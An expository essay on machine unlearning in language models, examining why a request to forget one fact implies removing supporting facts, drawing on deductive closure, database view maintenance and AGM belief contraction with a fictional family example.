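# The deductive closure of a forget request and why it cannot be fully specified

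## What does it mean to ask a model to forget one fact?

Machine unlearning is the removal of something from a trained model without training the whole model again. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and pick up many facts in the process. People want some of those facts removed. A person may object to private details about their family, a publisher to the use of its books, and a government to a public system that explains how to make a weapon. Training a new model on text without the disputed material would settle many of these complaints, but it costs far too much to do for every request, so researchers try to alter the existing model instead.

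The term "unlearning" dates from 2015, when the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace most of the early work to the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. This work starts from a list of training examples, called the forget set. The ideal result is the model that training without those examples would have produced. Because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, two runs never give quite the same model, so the formal standard compares probabilities. Any given outcome should be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the forget set. A common version lets the two probabilities differ,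 in either direction, by up to a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ.

A method can meet that standard perfectly without removing any knowledge from the model. Suppose a newspaper once printed a letter in which a woman called Camila mentions her son Wyatt, and twenty other pages in the training data mention him too. An operator can remove every trace of the letter's influence, and the model will still be able to identify Wyatt's mother, because a model trained without the letter could do so as well. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore want to call this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of named training data and use other words for the rest. They argue that "forget this knowledge" is a policy about behaviour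 and gives no baseline to check against. Both proposals still separate the deletion of listed data from the wider removal of knowledge or behaviour.

A forget request, as used here, is a demand that a model no longer know or reveal a stated fact, called the target fact. Such requests are common because, as Tan and Gong (2025) point out in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, regulators, business customers and product teams have no access to the training data and can only say what the model should not know. Even the company that holds the data may not be able to find every source of a fact. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that facts may derive from unknown records and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out.

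Unlike a list of documents, a fact has no obvious boundary. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Listing every training page that contains the fact doesn't settle where the boundary lies, because someone must still decide whether to include the page that gives the name of Wyatt's mother and the page that only reports whom Camila married.

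### Facts, rules and closure

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the question in a way that allows calculation. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, so (Camila, child, Wyatt) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. A knowledge base, K, is the set of facts a system holds. A rule is a statement, written with variables in place of names, that certain facts together imply another fact, and R is the set of rules in use.

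The family that serves as the example throughout grows out of one of theirs. The knowledge base has eight facts:

| Label | Fact | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| t (the target) | Camila's child is Wyatt | (Camila, child, Wyatt) |
| m | Wyatt's mother is Camila | (Wyatt, mother, Camila) |
| h | Camila's husband is Xavier | (Camila, husband, Xavier) |
| f | Wyatt's father is Xavier | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) |
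| n | Camila's child is Nora | (Camila, child, Nora) |
| s | Wyatt's sister is Nora | (Wyatt, sister, Nora) |
| i | Ivo's father is Wyatt | (Ivo, father, Wyatt) |
| g | Ivo's paternal grandmother is Camila | (Ivo, paternal grandmother, Camila) |

There are five rules. Wu and colleagues supply R1 to R3; R4 and R5 extend their set by a generation.

| Rule | In words | Form |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A person's mother has that person as a child | (Y, mother, X) → (X, child, Y) |
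| R2 | If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child | (X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y) |
| R3 | If X has child C and Y's sister is C, then Y is X's child | (X, child, C) ∧ (Y, sister, C) → (X, child, Y) |
| R4 | The mother of a child's father is the child's paternal grandmother | (Z, father, Y) ∧ (Y, mother, X) → (Z, paternal grandmother, X) |
| R5 | If Z's paternal grandmother is X and Z's father is Y, then Y is X's child | (Z, paternal grandmother, X) ∧ (Z, father, Y) → (X, child, Y) |

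The sign ∧ means "and". R2 is doubtful for families with a stepmother. We discuss this later, but for now we take the rules as given.

The deductive closure of a knowledge base K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), is K plus everything that the rules derive from it. Wu and colleagues define it as the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing. To compute it, one applies every rule to every matching combination of facts, adds the results, and repeats until no new facts appear.

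If a model holds only m (Wyatt's mother is Camila) and i (Ivo's father is Wyatt), the first round yields t from m by R1, and g from i and m by R4. In the second round, R5 combines g and i but yields only t, which is already in the set. So Ω({m, i}, R) = {m, i, t, g}. The full set of eight facts is already closed, since every rule that applies to it yields either t or g, and it contains both.

A support is a group of facts that together imply the target but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. The pair {h, f} is a support for t by R2. The pair {m, i} also implies t, but it isn't a support because m implies t on its own. A deletion set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to derive from the remaining facts.

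### What remains after the target goes

Suppose the operator removes only t. The remaining seven facts still include m, so R1 can rederive t in one step. The closure of the remaining facts, Ω(K \ {t}, R), is therefore the whole original knowledge base K. This is superficial unlearning, which removes the target fact but leaves some support for it. Wu and colleagues propose deep unlearning, which requires that the target not be in the closure of the remaining facts. Formally, t ∉ Ω(K \ U, R), where U is the set of facts the method actually removed.

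It takes a fair amount of deletion to get there. If m goes as well as t, R2 still derives t from Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Remove f to stop that, and R3 still derives t from Nora, who is Camila's child and Wyatt's sister. With s gone too, there is Ivo, whose father is Wyatt and whose paternal grandmother is Camila, and R5 applies. Only when g has followed t, m, f and s does every route close. The three facts left over, h, n and i, set off no rule at all. The request named one fact and the operator has removed five. (Removing h where this sequence removed f would have worked just as well, which raises a problem of its own.)

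Five out of eight is partly an effect of a small, tightly connected example, but the pattern holds on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for the family relationships, ten of which conclude that one person is another's child. They report that deep unlearning of a single fact in this network can require removing more than ten facts. They used fictitious people because real collections of facts turned out to be too incomplete. Some list one country as the neighbour of another but not the reverse, so a valid derivation fails because an entry is missing. With invented people, they could train a model on all 700 facts and know quite well what its knowledge base was supposed to contain.

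The definition applies no matter who does the reasoning. Wu and colleagues have in mind an adversary who gets h and f out of the model with two innocent questions and combines them on paper, so the model itself never has to draw the conclusion. Deep unlearning therefore limits which facts the model can retain, and reasoning poorly doesn't help a model meet the definition.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, extend the same contrast to current models, which hold facts with varying strength. In their Harry Potter example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. They give each fact a confidence between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model holds it, and rate a chain of supporting facts by its weakest member, since the inference needs all of them. Deep unlearning then requires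 that confidence in the target, and in the weakest fact of every chain on a given list, fall to a chosen threshold or below. Superficial unlearning is the same test with an empty list, so the strength of a claim that a method has "deeply" unlearned something depends on how complete the list is. Wang and colleagues make the list by searching the model for chains and checking them, and they acknowledge that the search can miss some.

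### Three groups of facts

The operator who takes the request seriously also has to decide about facts other than t, which are related to t in different ways.

Some of these facts are conclusions that follow from the target. If Wyatt is Camila's child and Ivo is Wyatt's, then g follows: Camila is Ivo's grandmother. Strictly, R4 derives g from m, but m and t express the same relationship in opposite directions. A model may have inferred g from the link between Camila and Wyatt, or it may have read it on a page about Ivo. Either way, it can retain g after forgetting t. Whether it should is unclear, because the definition of deep unlearning doesn't forbid keeping conclusions in general. In this example, g is a problem only because R5 derives t from g and i.

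Then there are premises that imply the target. The clearest example is m, which implies t on its own. Hardly anyone would accept that a model had forgotten t if it could still name Wyatt's mother.

The facts that are hardest to spot imply the target only in combination, as h does with f, n with s, and g with i. Of the eight facts in the example, only t and m mention both Camila and Wyatt. Each of the three pairs connects them through a third person (Xavier, Nora or Ivo). A filter that looked for the two names together would catch t and m but pass the other six. A careful reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would do the same, because none of the six gives Camila's secret away on its own. The fact g also belongs among the conclusions, so the groups overlap.

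Wang and colleagues contrast their work on deep unlearning with multi-hop knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact in a model and then check whether the model's answers about its consequences change too. Multi-hop editing deals with what follows from a fact, while deep unlearning deals with the facts from which the target could be deduced. Much of the unlearning literature has considered neither. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods concentrate on isolated facts and often overlook the inferences between them, so a fact presumed forgotten may still be deducible from related facts.

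### The people on either side of a request

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the requester, who submits the request, the authorizing party, who approves it, and the operator, who carries it out. One party may hold more than one of these roles. Each role has a different stake in how much the request covers.

If Camila is the requester, she names one sentence because people identify facts that way, but she presumably wants nobody to be able to learn from the model that Wyatt is her son. If the model refuses to name her child but still gives her husband's name and the name of Wyatt's father, she has gained very little. She may not notice, because the natural check is to ask the question she wanted the model to stop answering, and a superficially unlearned model passes that check. Xu and colleagues note that refusal alone does not establish removal.

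The operator can't act on a wish about a link between two people, because most methods need someone to write examples of what to forget. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of how to rid models of outdated programming knowledge, observes that how these examples are constructed determines what a method is expected to remove and whether anyone can evaluate it meaningfully. If the operator writes down only t, the method will target t and will very likely be tested on t. If the operator writes down everything in the family's neighbourhood, Camila will be satisfied, but the model will also lose knowledge about Xavier, Nora and Ivo, who asked for nothing and may want it to get their relatives right. Researchers call the loss of knowledge beyond the target a side effect.

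The authorizing party, perhaps a privacy officer or a court, has approved the removal of one sentence. In the sequence above, the operator also removed the names of Wyatt's father, his sister and his son's grandmother, which were correct but not part of the request. Someone has to decide whether the approval covers these additional removals, preferably before the operator starts.

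## Must the conclusions drawn from the fact go too?

Database designers faced this question decades before anyone tried to make a language model forget. Their usual answer is that when someone deletes a stored fact, the system also withdraws each conclusion it derived from that fact, unless another derivation of that conclusion survives. In the family example, g (Ivo's paternal grandmother is Camila) follows by R4 from m (Wyatt's mother is Camila) and i (Ivo's father is Wyatt). Deleting m breaks that derivation, so g should go too unless the system also has it from elsewhere.

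Truth-maintenance systems follow the same rule. AI researchers began building them in the 1970s for programs that reason from assumptions and may have to drop some of them. In the version Jon Doyle published in 1979, the program keeps a list of reasons for each belief. A belief is "in" while at least one of its reasons holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the program checks everything that relied on it.

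### Delete and rederive

A database view is a table that the system computes from other tables by rules. Many systems save the result to avoid recomputing it for every query. *Materialized Views* (Gupta and Mumick) likens the saved copy to a cache, because it goes out of date when the underlying data change. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes two ways to correct the copy without recomputing all of it.

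The simpler one, counting, stores the number of derivations with each derived fact. Their example is a network with one-way links from a to b, b to c, b to e, a to d and d to c. The system derives the pairs of points that are two links apart. There are two routes from a to c, through b and through d, but only one from a to e, through b. Deleting the link from a to b lowers the count for a and c to one and the count for a and e to zero, so the system keeps the first pair and drops the second.

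Counting derivations goes wrong when conclusions can support each other. Suppose a database stores m, i and the fact that Camila is a woman, and someone adds a rule that a woman is the paternal grandmother of her son's children. Then t and i yield g, while g and i yield t by R5. If someone deletes m, t and g each lose one immediate derivation but keep the other, so neither count reaches zero and both facts stay. But the database now stores only that Ivo's father is Wyatt and that Camila is a woman, which doesn't connect Camila to either of them.

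Delete-and-rederive, the other method, avoids the trap by deleting too much at the start. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, set it out for general rules, including rules whose conclusions feed back into them. Once someone has named the stored facts to delete, the steps are:

1. Remove those facts, then every fact that has any derivation using a removed fact, and continue until nothing more falls. Other derivations don't count at this stage.
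2. Look through the removed facts and put back any that the database still stores explicitly, or that a rule derives in one step from what is left.
3. Apply the rules to whatever came back, and repeat until nothing new appears.

Gupta and colleagues proved that the updated view contains a fact exactly when that fact has a derivation from the stored facts that remain. The method therefore computes Ω(K \ U, R), the closure of the remaining facts, without starting from scratch. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends the method to rules that refer to time and gives the same kind of proof.

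Here is what happens to the family when an operator deletes m, depending on whether the database stores g itself:

| Stage | Database stores m and i | Database stores m, i and g |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | m, i, t, g | m, i, t, g |
| After step 1 | i | i |
| After step 2 | i | i, g |
| After step 3 | i | i, g, t |

The two databases start with the same four facts. In the left-hand column, the target disappears and so does its neighbour. In the right-hand column, g returns because the database stores it in its own right, and R5 then derives t again from g and i. The result would be the same if the database had also stored t and the operator had deleted it along with m. The algorithm is working correctly, since g and i do imply t.

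So a conclusion can become a premise. An operator who checks only what followed from the deleted facts would keep g as harmless because it has its own source, but g would reveal the target. Deleting either g or i as well would prevent this. Delete-and-rederive can't help choose between them, because it starts from a list of facts to delete and works forwards to their consequences.

Checking whether a removed fact has another derivation can also take more work than the original reasoning. The system does this by running the rules backwards, from a conclusion to its possible premises. In an example from Hu and colleagues, deriving all the conclusions takes work proportional to the size of the data, n, while checking them after a deletion takes work proportional to n². Their improved versions keep counts for some derivations, which removes or reduces the backward search.

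### Where each fact came from

Provenance is a record of which stored facts produced each derived one. Gupta and colleagues keep only the number of derivations, which is enough to decide whether a conclusion stays. A full record also shows what is keeping it there. For the right-hand database in the table, the entries would be:

- t: from m, or from g and i together
- g: stored, or from m and i together

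A longer derivation of t goes from m and i through g, but it adds nothing, since m alone is enough. To see the effect of deleting m, the operator crosses out every entry that contains it. One entry for t remains, and it contains g and i, so the operator knows before deleting anything that t will be derived again from those two facts.

Database theorists write such records algebraically, adding alternative derivations and multiplying the facts that each derivation needs together. The record for t becomes m + g·i. If a deleted fact counts as 0 and a retained one as 1, the sum gives the number of derivations left. Deleting m gives 0 + 1·1 = 1, so t survives. Deleting both m and g gives 0 + 0·1 = 0.

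A language model has no record like this. Training adjusts the same large set of numbers on every sentence, and nothing marks whether the model read g about Ivo or inferred it. The operator therefore can't tell which column of the table applies. In their survey, Xu and colleagues ask operators to disclose unknown lineage separately, instead of counting it among the paths they have tested. This disclosure is honest, but it doesn't settle what to do with g in the meantime.

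### Foundations and coherence

People don't keep good records of their reasons either, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that. Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) contrasts two positions. On the foundations view, people should hold a belief only while they still have a justification for it. On the coherence view, they may keep a belief without one until they have a reason against it, and should then change their beliefs as little as possible. Doyle's program implements something close to the foundations view.

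Harman's best-known case concerns a student, Karen, whose aptitude test shows a talent for science and music but little for history. She did well in history and badly in music, so she concludes that her history course must have been easy and that she hadn't worked hard enough at music. Some days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else, but by then she may have forgotten why she came to think the history course was easy. On the foundations view she should give the belief up anyway. Harman thinks this is too demanding, because people would have to remember the grounds of everything they believe, and he largely sides with coherence. But he says people should abandon a belief when they realize that their reasons for it were no good.

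Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the formal theory of belief change, defended the coherence view in a 1990 paper on the dispute. He argued that a theory of belief change can do without recorded reasons. If it ranks beliefs by how reluctant a person would be to give them up, we can use the ranking to work out many of the cases where one belief is a reason for another.

The two views differ on what a forget request should remove. The conclusion that Camila has at least two children is not in the table of facts, but it follows from t and n (Camila's child is Nora). If it has no other source, the foundations view requires that it go with t, because its grounds have gone. The coherence view allows it to stay, because losing t is no reason to think it false. The definition of deep unlearning also allows it to stay, because the conclusion doesn't reveal that Wyatt is the other child.

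The verdicts on g are less clear. A foundations theorist would keep g if the system learned it from a page about Ivo. This protects Camila badly, because someone can combine g with i regardless of where g came from. A coherence theorist sees no reason to drop g merely because m has gone. But Gärdenfors's formal theory treats a person's beliefs as closed under logic, so anyone who holds g, i and R5 also holds t. Removing t therefore requires giving up at least one of those three, wherever it came from.

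I think neither view quite fits a privacy request, because both are about what it is reasonable to believe, and Camila hasn't claimed that t is false.

 

Corrections differ from privacy requests. If a court finds that a man did not commit the crime he was convicted of, any conclusion a system drew from the conviction alone, such as that he is a bad risk as a tenant, has lost its only support, and Harman's proviso applies to it. After a privacy request the conclusions are still true, and the stronger reason to remove one is that someone could infer the target from it.

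### Do models carry a change through to its consequences?

An operator might hope that g will fade from the model on its own once t and m have gone. The closest evidence comes from multi-hop knowledge editing, which tests the consequences of changing a fact. The standard test is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues published in 2024 in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains about 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts that should change and facts that should not.

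Suppose an editor changes Wyatt's mother from Camila to Dana. Logical generalization requires that the model now also answer that Dana's child is Wyatt. Compositionality I covers chains that continue from the new value, such as the birthplace of Wyatt's mother, which should now be Dana's. Compositionality II covers chains that reach the edited person from someone else, such as the mother of Ivo's father, and this kind of chain leads to g. Preservation requires that a relation with several values keep its existing ones when a new one is added, so a new child for Camila shouldn't displace Nora.

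According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that alter the model's weights averaged below 50 per cent in the 2024 results, with many failures in logical generalization and compositionality. Larger models did better, and edits to famous subjects caused more errors. Cohen and colleagues got their best scores by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. This suggests that models can often work out the consequences of a fact in the prompt, even when an edit to the weights doesn't carry over to them.

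Later editing methods have improved some of these scores more than others. *SUIT* (2025) introduces one such method and compares it with two others on 100 edits to well-known subjects:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.188 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.074 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.210 | 0.482 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SUIT | 0.257 | 0.497 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

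The paper describes its method as strongly robust to ripple effects. This is fair for preservation, but about three quarters of the logical consequences still did not follow after the edits. The three zeros for Compositionality II look suspicious and may mean that few of the 100 edits had a usable question of that type.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs the test on models that fill in the words of a passage in any order instead of writing from left to right, but its samples are small. The benchmark scores consequences only where the edit itself succeeded. On the facts that both editing conditions changed successfully, logical generalization was 0.33 for one model, based on nine facts, and 0.50 for the other, based on eight.

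Both newer tests used famous subjects, the hardest group, and measured whether new consequences appear, so neither directly tests whether old ones persist after a deletion. But a model that recomputed its conclusions from their premises would have done much better on these tests. The results fit a model that stores many of its conclusions separately, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, so an operator who removes t and m shouldn't count on g disappearing with them.

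### Assistants with a written memory

Many assistants now store notes about their users outside the model. Software writes these notes, so it can also record where each one came from. Xu and colleagues include derived notes in what they call the operational closure of a request, along with any state from which the target could return. They warn that deleting a source record doesn't show that the items that depend on it are free of its influence.

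Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, build a memory of this kind. It is a graph in which arrows run from raw memories, such as messages, to the summaries, reflections and other items that the assistant derived from them. For a set F of memories to delete, they define the dependency closure as every derived item that the arrows reach from F:

Dep(F) = {v : x ⇝ v for some x in F}

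where v is a derived item and x ⇝ v means that a path of arrows leads from x to v. Despite the similar name, this differs from the deductive closure, which starts from the facts the system keeps.

Under their formula, the system removes everything in Dep(F), but the procedure they describe removes less. It marks reflections as outdated, lowers a reference count on items that several memories share, and removes only those whose count reaches zero.

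The two versions give different results for Ivo. Suppose one message states m, another states i, and the assistant derives g and saves it as a shared item. The user then deletes the first message. The formula correctly removes g. The procedure keeps g if it counts source memories, because g still has a reference from the message about i, although that message alone contains nothing about a grandmother. Gupta and colleagues would have counted one derivation that needs both facts, so their count would have fallen to zero.

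Suppose a third message states g outright. The formula removes the derived item even though this message supports it. The message stays in the store, so the assistant can still read g from it. Reference counting keeps the item. Neither version checks whether t can be derived again from g and i.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the system on medical exam questions, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a memory of 2,000 entries. After they deleted 100 questions from one set, MedQA, accuracy from memory on those questions fell from 78 to 14 per cent, while accuracy on the retained ones rose from 54 to 56. On two other sets, accuracy on the deleted questions fell from 84 to 30 and from 68 to 26. In the full system, however, most of the forgetting came from retraining the model. Accuracy on the deleted MedQA questions was 73 per cent with the complete method, 74.33 with retraining alone and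 85.67 with memory cleaning alone. The method includes retraining because the model may otherwise supply the deleted fact from its own weights, after which the assistant writes it back into memory. These tests mostly concern stored questions and answers, so they provide little evidence about conclusions that depend on several memories at once.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can forget such conclusions. Its benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long simulated conversations between a user and an assistant, with 135 requests to forget something. Thirteen of these requests are inferential, meaning that the information to be forgotten never appears in the conversation but follows from at least two facts that do. In one, the user demands that the assistant delete "that inferred detail about how long I have lived in my current home". A test question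 then prompts the assistant to combine where the user lives with when they moved in.

Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the forget requests. An assistant gets credit for forgetting an inferred fact only if it can infer that fact in the second version, so failures of reasoning aren't counted as forgetting. Xie and colleagues also try to extract each target in five other ways, including asking the assistant to reconstruct it from related facts still in memory.

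The tests covered six memory systems, and a model with the whole conversation in its prompt, on up to three underlying models. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and most passed none. Passing requires correct answers to every question about the request and to three about unrelated facts. On the reconstruction questions, which test whether the fact can still be extracted, no memory system scored above 27.2 per cent, and the model with the whole conversation scored 37.4 per cent at best. These scores also drop when the same question fails to extract the fact from the twin, so they make the leakage look slightly worse than it is.

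Much of the failure occurs because several of the systems can't delete anything during a conversation, and some just store the forget request as another note. Thirteen inferential requests are too few for firm conclusions about that type, and Xie and colleagues treat differences between types as descriptive. They identify requests to forget a whole category of information or everything from a certain period as the hardest.

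An inferred fact has no entry of its own to delete, so BEMULA accepts two ways of complying with a request to forget it. The assistant may keep the source facts and decline to draw the conclusion, or it may delete the sources too. Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning accepts only the deletion of sources, because anyone who obtains a user's address and moving date can calculate how long they have lived there. But deleting the sources may leave a user who wanted to hide their length of residence with an assistant that no longer knows where they live. BEMULA doesn't count this loss as excessive deletion, because it excludes the source facts from that check.

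## Does logic single out one correct result?

An operator can hide how long a user has lived at an address by deleting either the address or the moving date, and the two options work equally well. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of such choices in 1985, now called AGM after their initials, which describes how to give up a belief rationally. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, where repealing a norm achieves nothing if other norms still imply it.

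The AGM term for giving up a belief is contraction. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, gives the example of a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty because he confessed, then learns that the confession was extorted. She goes back to having no opinion rather than concluding that he is innocent. Similarly, after a forget request, the system should have no view on whether Wyatt is Camila's child.

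### Six requirements

In AGM a person's beliefs form a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members. This is a much larger set than Ω(K, R), because classical logic also yields sentences built with "or", "not" and "if". Nobody has all of them in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer, which is that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing. If K is the belief set and p the sentence to give up, K ÷ p is the belief set that remains. It has to meet six basic postulates:

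| Postulate | Requirement on K ÷ p |
|---|---|
| Closure | It contains all its own logical consequences |
| Success | It does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | It contains nothing that was not in K |
| Vacuity | If K did not imply p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | Giving up a logically equivalent sentence has the same result |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything that was in K |

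If the family rules count as part of the logic, success for t is what Wu and colleagues call deep unlearning. Vacuity suits privacy cases less well. If a system holds only that Camila's child is either Wyatt or Bruno, that statement doesn't imply t, so contraction by t leaves it unchanged, although Camila might well want it removed.

### One belief is enough to force a choice

Suppose a person's only belief is p, "Camila's child is Wyatt", and their language has just one other basic sentence, q, "Lima is cloudy". The person has no view about Lima. Their belief set still contains three different sentences apart from logical truths: p, "p or q", and "p or not q", because anyone who believes p is committed to the other two (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2014, *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*).

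Removing p alone is not enough to forget it. For example, if q is "Lima is cloudy," then "p or q" and "p or not q" together imply p, because q is either true or false. At least one of these two statements must also be removed, and there is no logical reason to choose one over the other.

AGM describes the options as remainders, the largest subsets of K that do not imply the target. Here there are two, one containing "p or q" and the other "p or not q". Keeping a single remainder, which logicians call maxichoice contraction, removes the least from K. But a person who keeps "p or q" thinks that if Camila's child isn't Wyatt, Lima must be cloudy, so a photograph of clear skies over Lima would reveal that the child is Wyatt. In a richer language the same thing happens with every other sentence. The person ends up with exactly one fully detailed picture of how p could be false, and can deduce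 p from any truth that conflicts with it.

The opposite policy, full meet contraction, keeps only what all the remainders share. This avoids an arbitrary choice but loses far too much. Suppose the person also believes that Lima is in Peru. Full meet contraction by p drops that belief, keeping only the weaker "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then Lima is in Peru".

Partial meet contraction, the construction AGM adopts, lies between the two. A selection function picks one or more remainders most worth keeping, and the result is what they have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on belief sets satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction, but their theorem doesn't determine which remainders to pick. Booth and colleagues add that every belief set between the full meet result and a maxichoice result is the result of some partial meet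 contraction. The postulates therefore exclude clear mistakes but allow every belief set in that range.

### What recovery would leave behind

Recovery is the most disputed of the six postulates. Adding p back can restore a belief k only if the remaining set still contains "if p, then k", so recovery requires K ÷ p to keep "if p, then k" for every k in the original set.

Recovery, the principle that giving up a belief and then regaining it restores all the original beliefs, sometimes seems right. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to where she started. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child, recovery restores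 the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, though they came only from the novel. In another case, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If this person later hears that George is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and recovery also restores the belief that he is a mass murderer.

Bonanno defends the recovery postulate by reading K ÷ p as the set of beliefs that a person holds and would still hold on the supposition that p is false. When the person drops the supposition, the original beliefs return. He allows that recovery is more open to question where contraction describes an actual change of belief, and forgetting is such a change.

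Suppose the system also holds that Camila gave birth to Wyatt in Porto. That implies t, so the system must remove it along with t. Under recovery, the system keeps "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then she gave birth to him in Porto". A user who has heard about Wyatt from a neighbour can combine the two and learn that the birth was in Porto. Even on its own, the sentence hints that t is true, because few people would write down something so specific about a son who didn't exist. I expect most requesters would object. An operator might want recovery in order to undo a fraudulent request, but a locked backup would do that without leaving hints in the working system.

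Logicians have found it hard to drop recovery while keeping closed belief sets. One natural substitute requires only that every belief given up helped in some way to imply p, but on closed sets this requirement implies recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's "severe withdrawal" avoids recovery, but for any two beliefs, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. If a scholar has one belief about where she parked her car and another about who wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one she can't give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a plausible alternative as an open problem.

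A simpler logic doesn't help much either. The five family rules are Horn clauses, meaning each derives one fact from one or more others and never concludes an "or". Booth and colleagues report that recovery can fail in a logic limited to Horn clauses. But "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then she gave birth to him in Porto" is a Horn clause, and every remainder for t keeps it, so recovery can fail when a rule is removed but not when a single fact like t is.

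### Lists of beliefs and kernel contraction

Many of these problems come from sentences that people are committed to only because they follow from other beliefs. Someone who thinks that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no other reason to believe it. A belief base is a list, normally finite, of the sentences a person believes in their own right, so it leaves such sentences out. A belief that only follows from the list is lost when the sentences supporting it are removed. The eight facts about Camila's family are a belief base.

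Belief bases don't satisfy recovery, the principle that putting a removed belief back restores everything lost with it. A forget request needs recovery to fail. If a base lists "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", removing the first means removing the second too, since a coin that landed heads must have been tossed. Putting the first back doesn't restore the second, because the base never listed "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads".

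If beliefs are kept as a list, the result of revising them can depend on how the list is written. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two lists have the same logical consequences, but when both men learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

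In 1994 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed kernel contraction, a contraction method that starts from the supports, which he called kernels. An incision function selects at least one member of every kernel, and the operator removes the selected members. The function may select only members of kernels, so a fact about Xavier's job, which belongs to no kernel, would be kept.

Under the family rules, the kernels for t are {t}, {m}, {h, f}, {n, s} and {g, i}. Any incision must therefore remove t, m and at least one fact from each pair. The remaining facts contain no complete support for t, so the removed facts are a deletion set. The smallest incisions remove five facts, as the operator did earlier.

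From each pair the operator may keep one fact, keep the other, or keep neither. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 permissible results. In eight of them three facts survive, and in one nothing does. Partial meet contraction works on lists too, and here it gives the same 27. Its remainders are the eight groups of three facts, such as {h, n, i}. No fact belongs to all eight, so full meet contraction, the policy that avoids arbitrary choices, would erase the whole list. (On other lists kernel contraction can permit results that partial meet contraction does not.)

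The same structure appears in fault diagnosis. In *Local Diagnosis*, Wassermann shows that Hansson's incisions correspond loosely to the "hitting sets" that Raymond Reiter used in 1987 to diagnose broken devices. In her example, component Y of a circuit should switch on when its input is off, and component Z should then switch on the output. If the input and output are both off, Y or Z must be faulty, but logic alone doesn't determine which. An engineer can find out by testing the two components, but no test would settle whether to delete h or f, because both are true.

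### Who ranks the facts?

Gärdenfors's solution was to rank beliefs by what he called epistemic entrenchment and give up the lowest-ranked first. To stop R2 from yielding t, the operator must give up "h and f". The operator gives up h and keeps f if h ranks below f, and gives up both if they rank equally.

A ranking must meet several conditions, including that any two sentences can be compared and that no sentence ranks below one that implies it. Since m implies t, t ranks at least as high as m, and anyone who gives up t must give up m too. Contractions based on such rankings are exactly the partial meet contractions that satisfy two further postulates about giving up "p and q". The first requires that any belief that would survive giving up p, and would also survive giving up q, survive giving up "p and q". The second requires that, if giving up "p and q" means losing p, every belief that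 survives would also survive giving up p alone.

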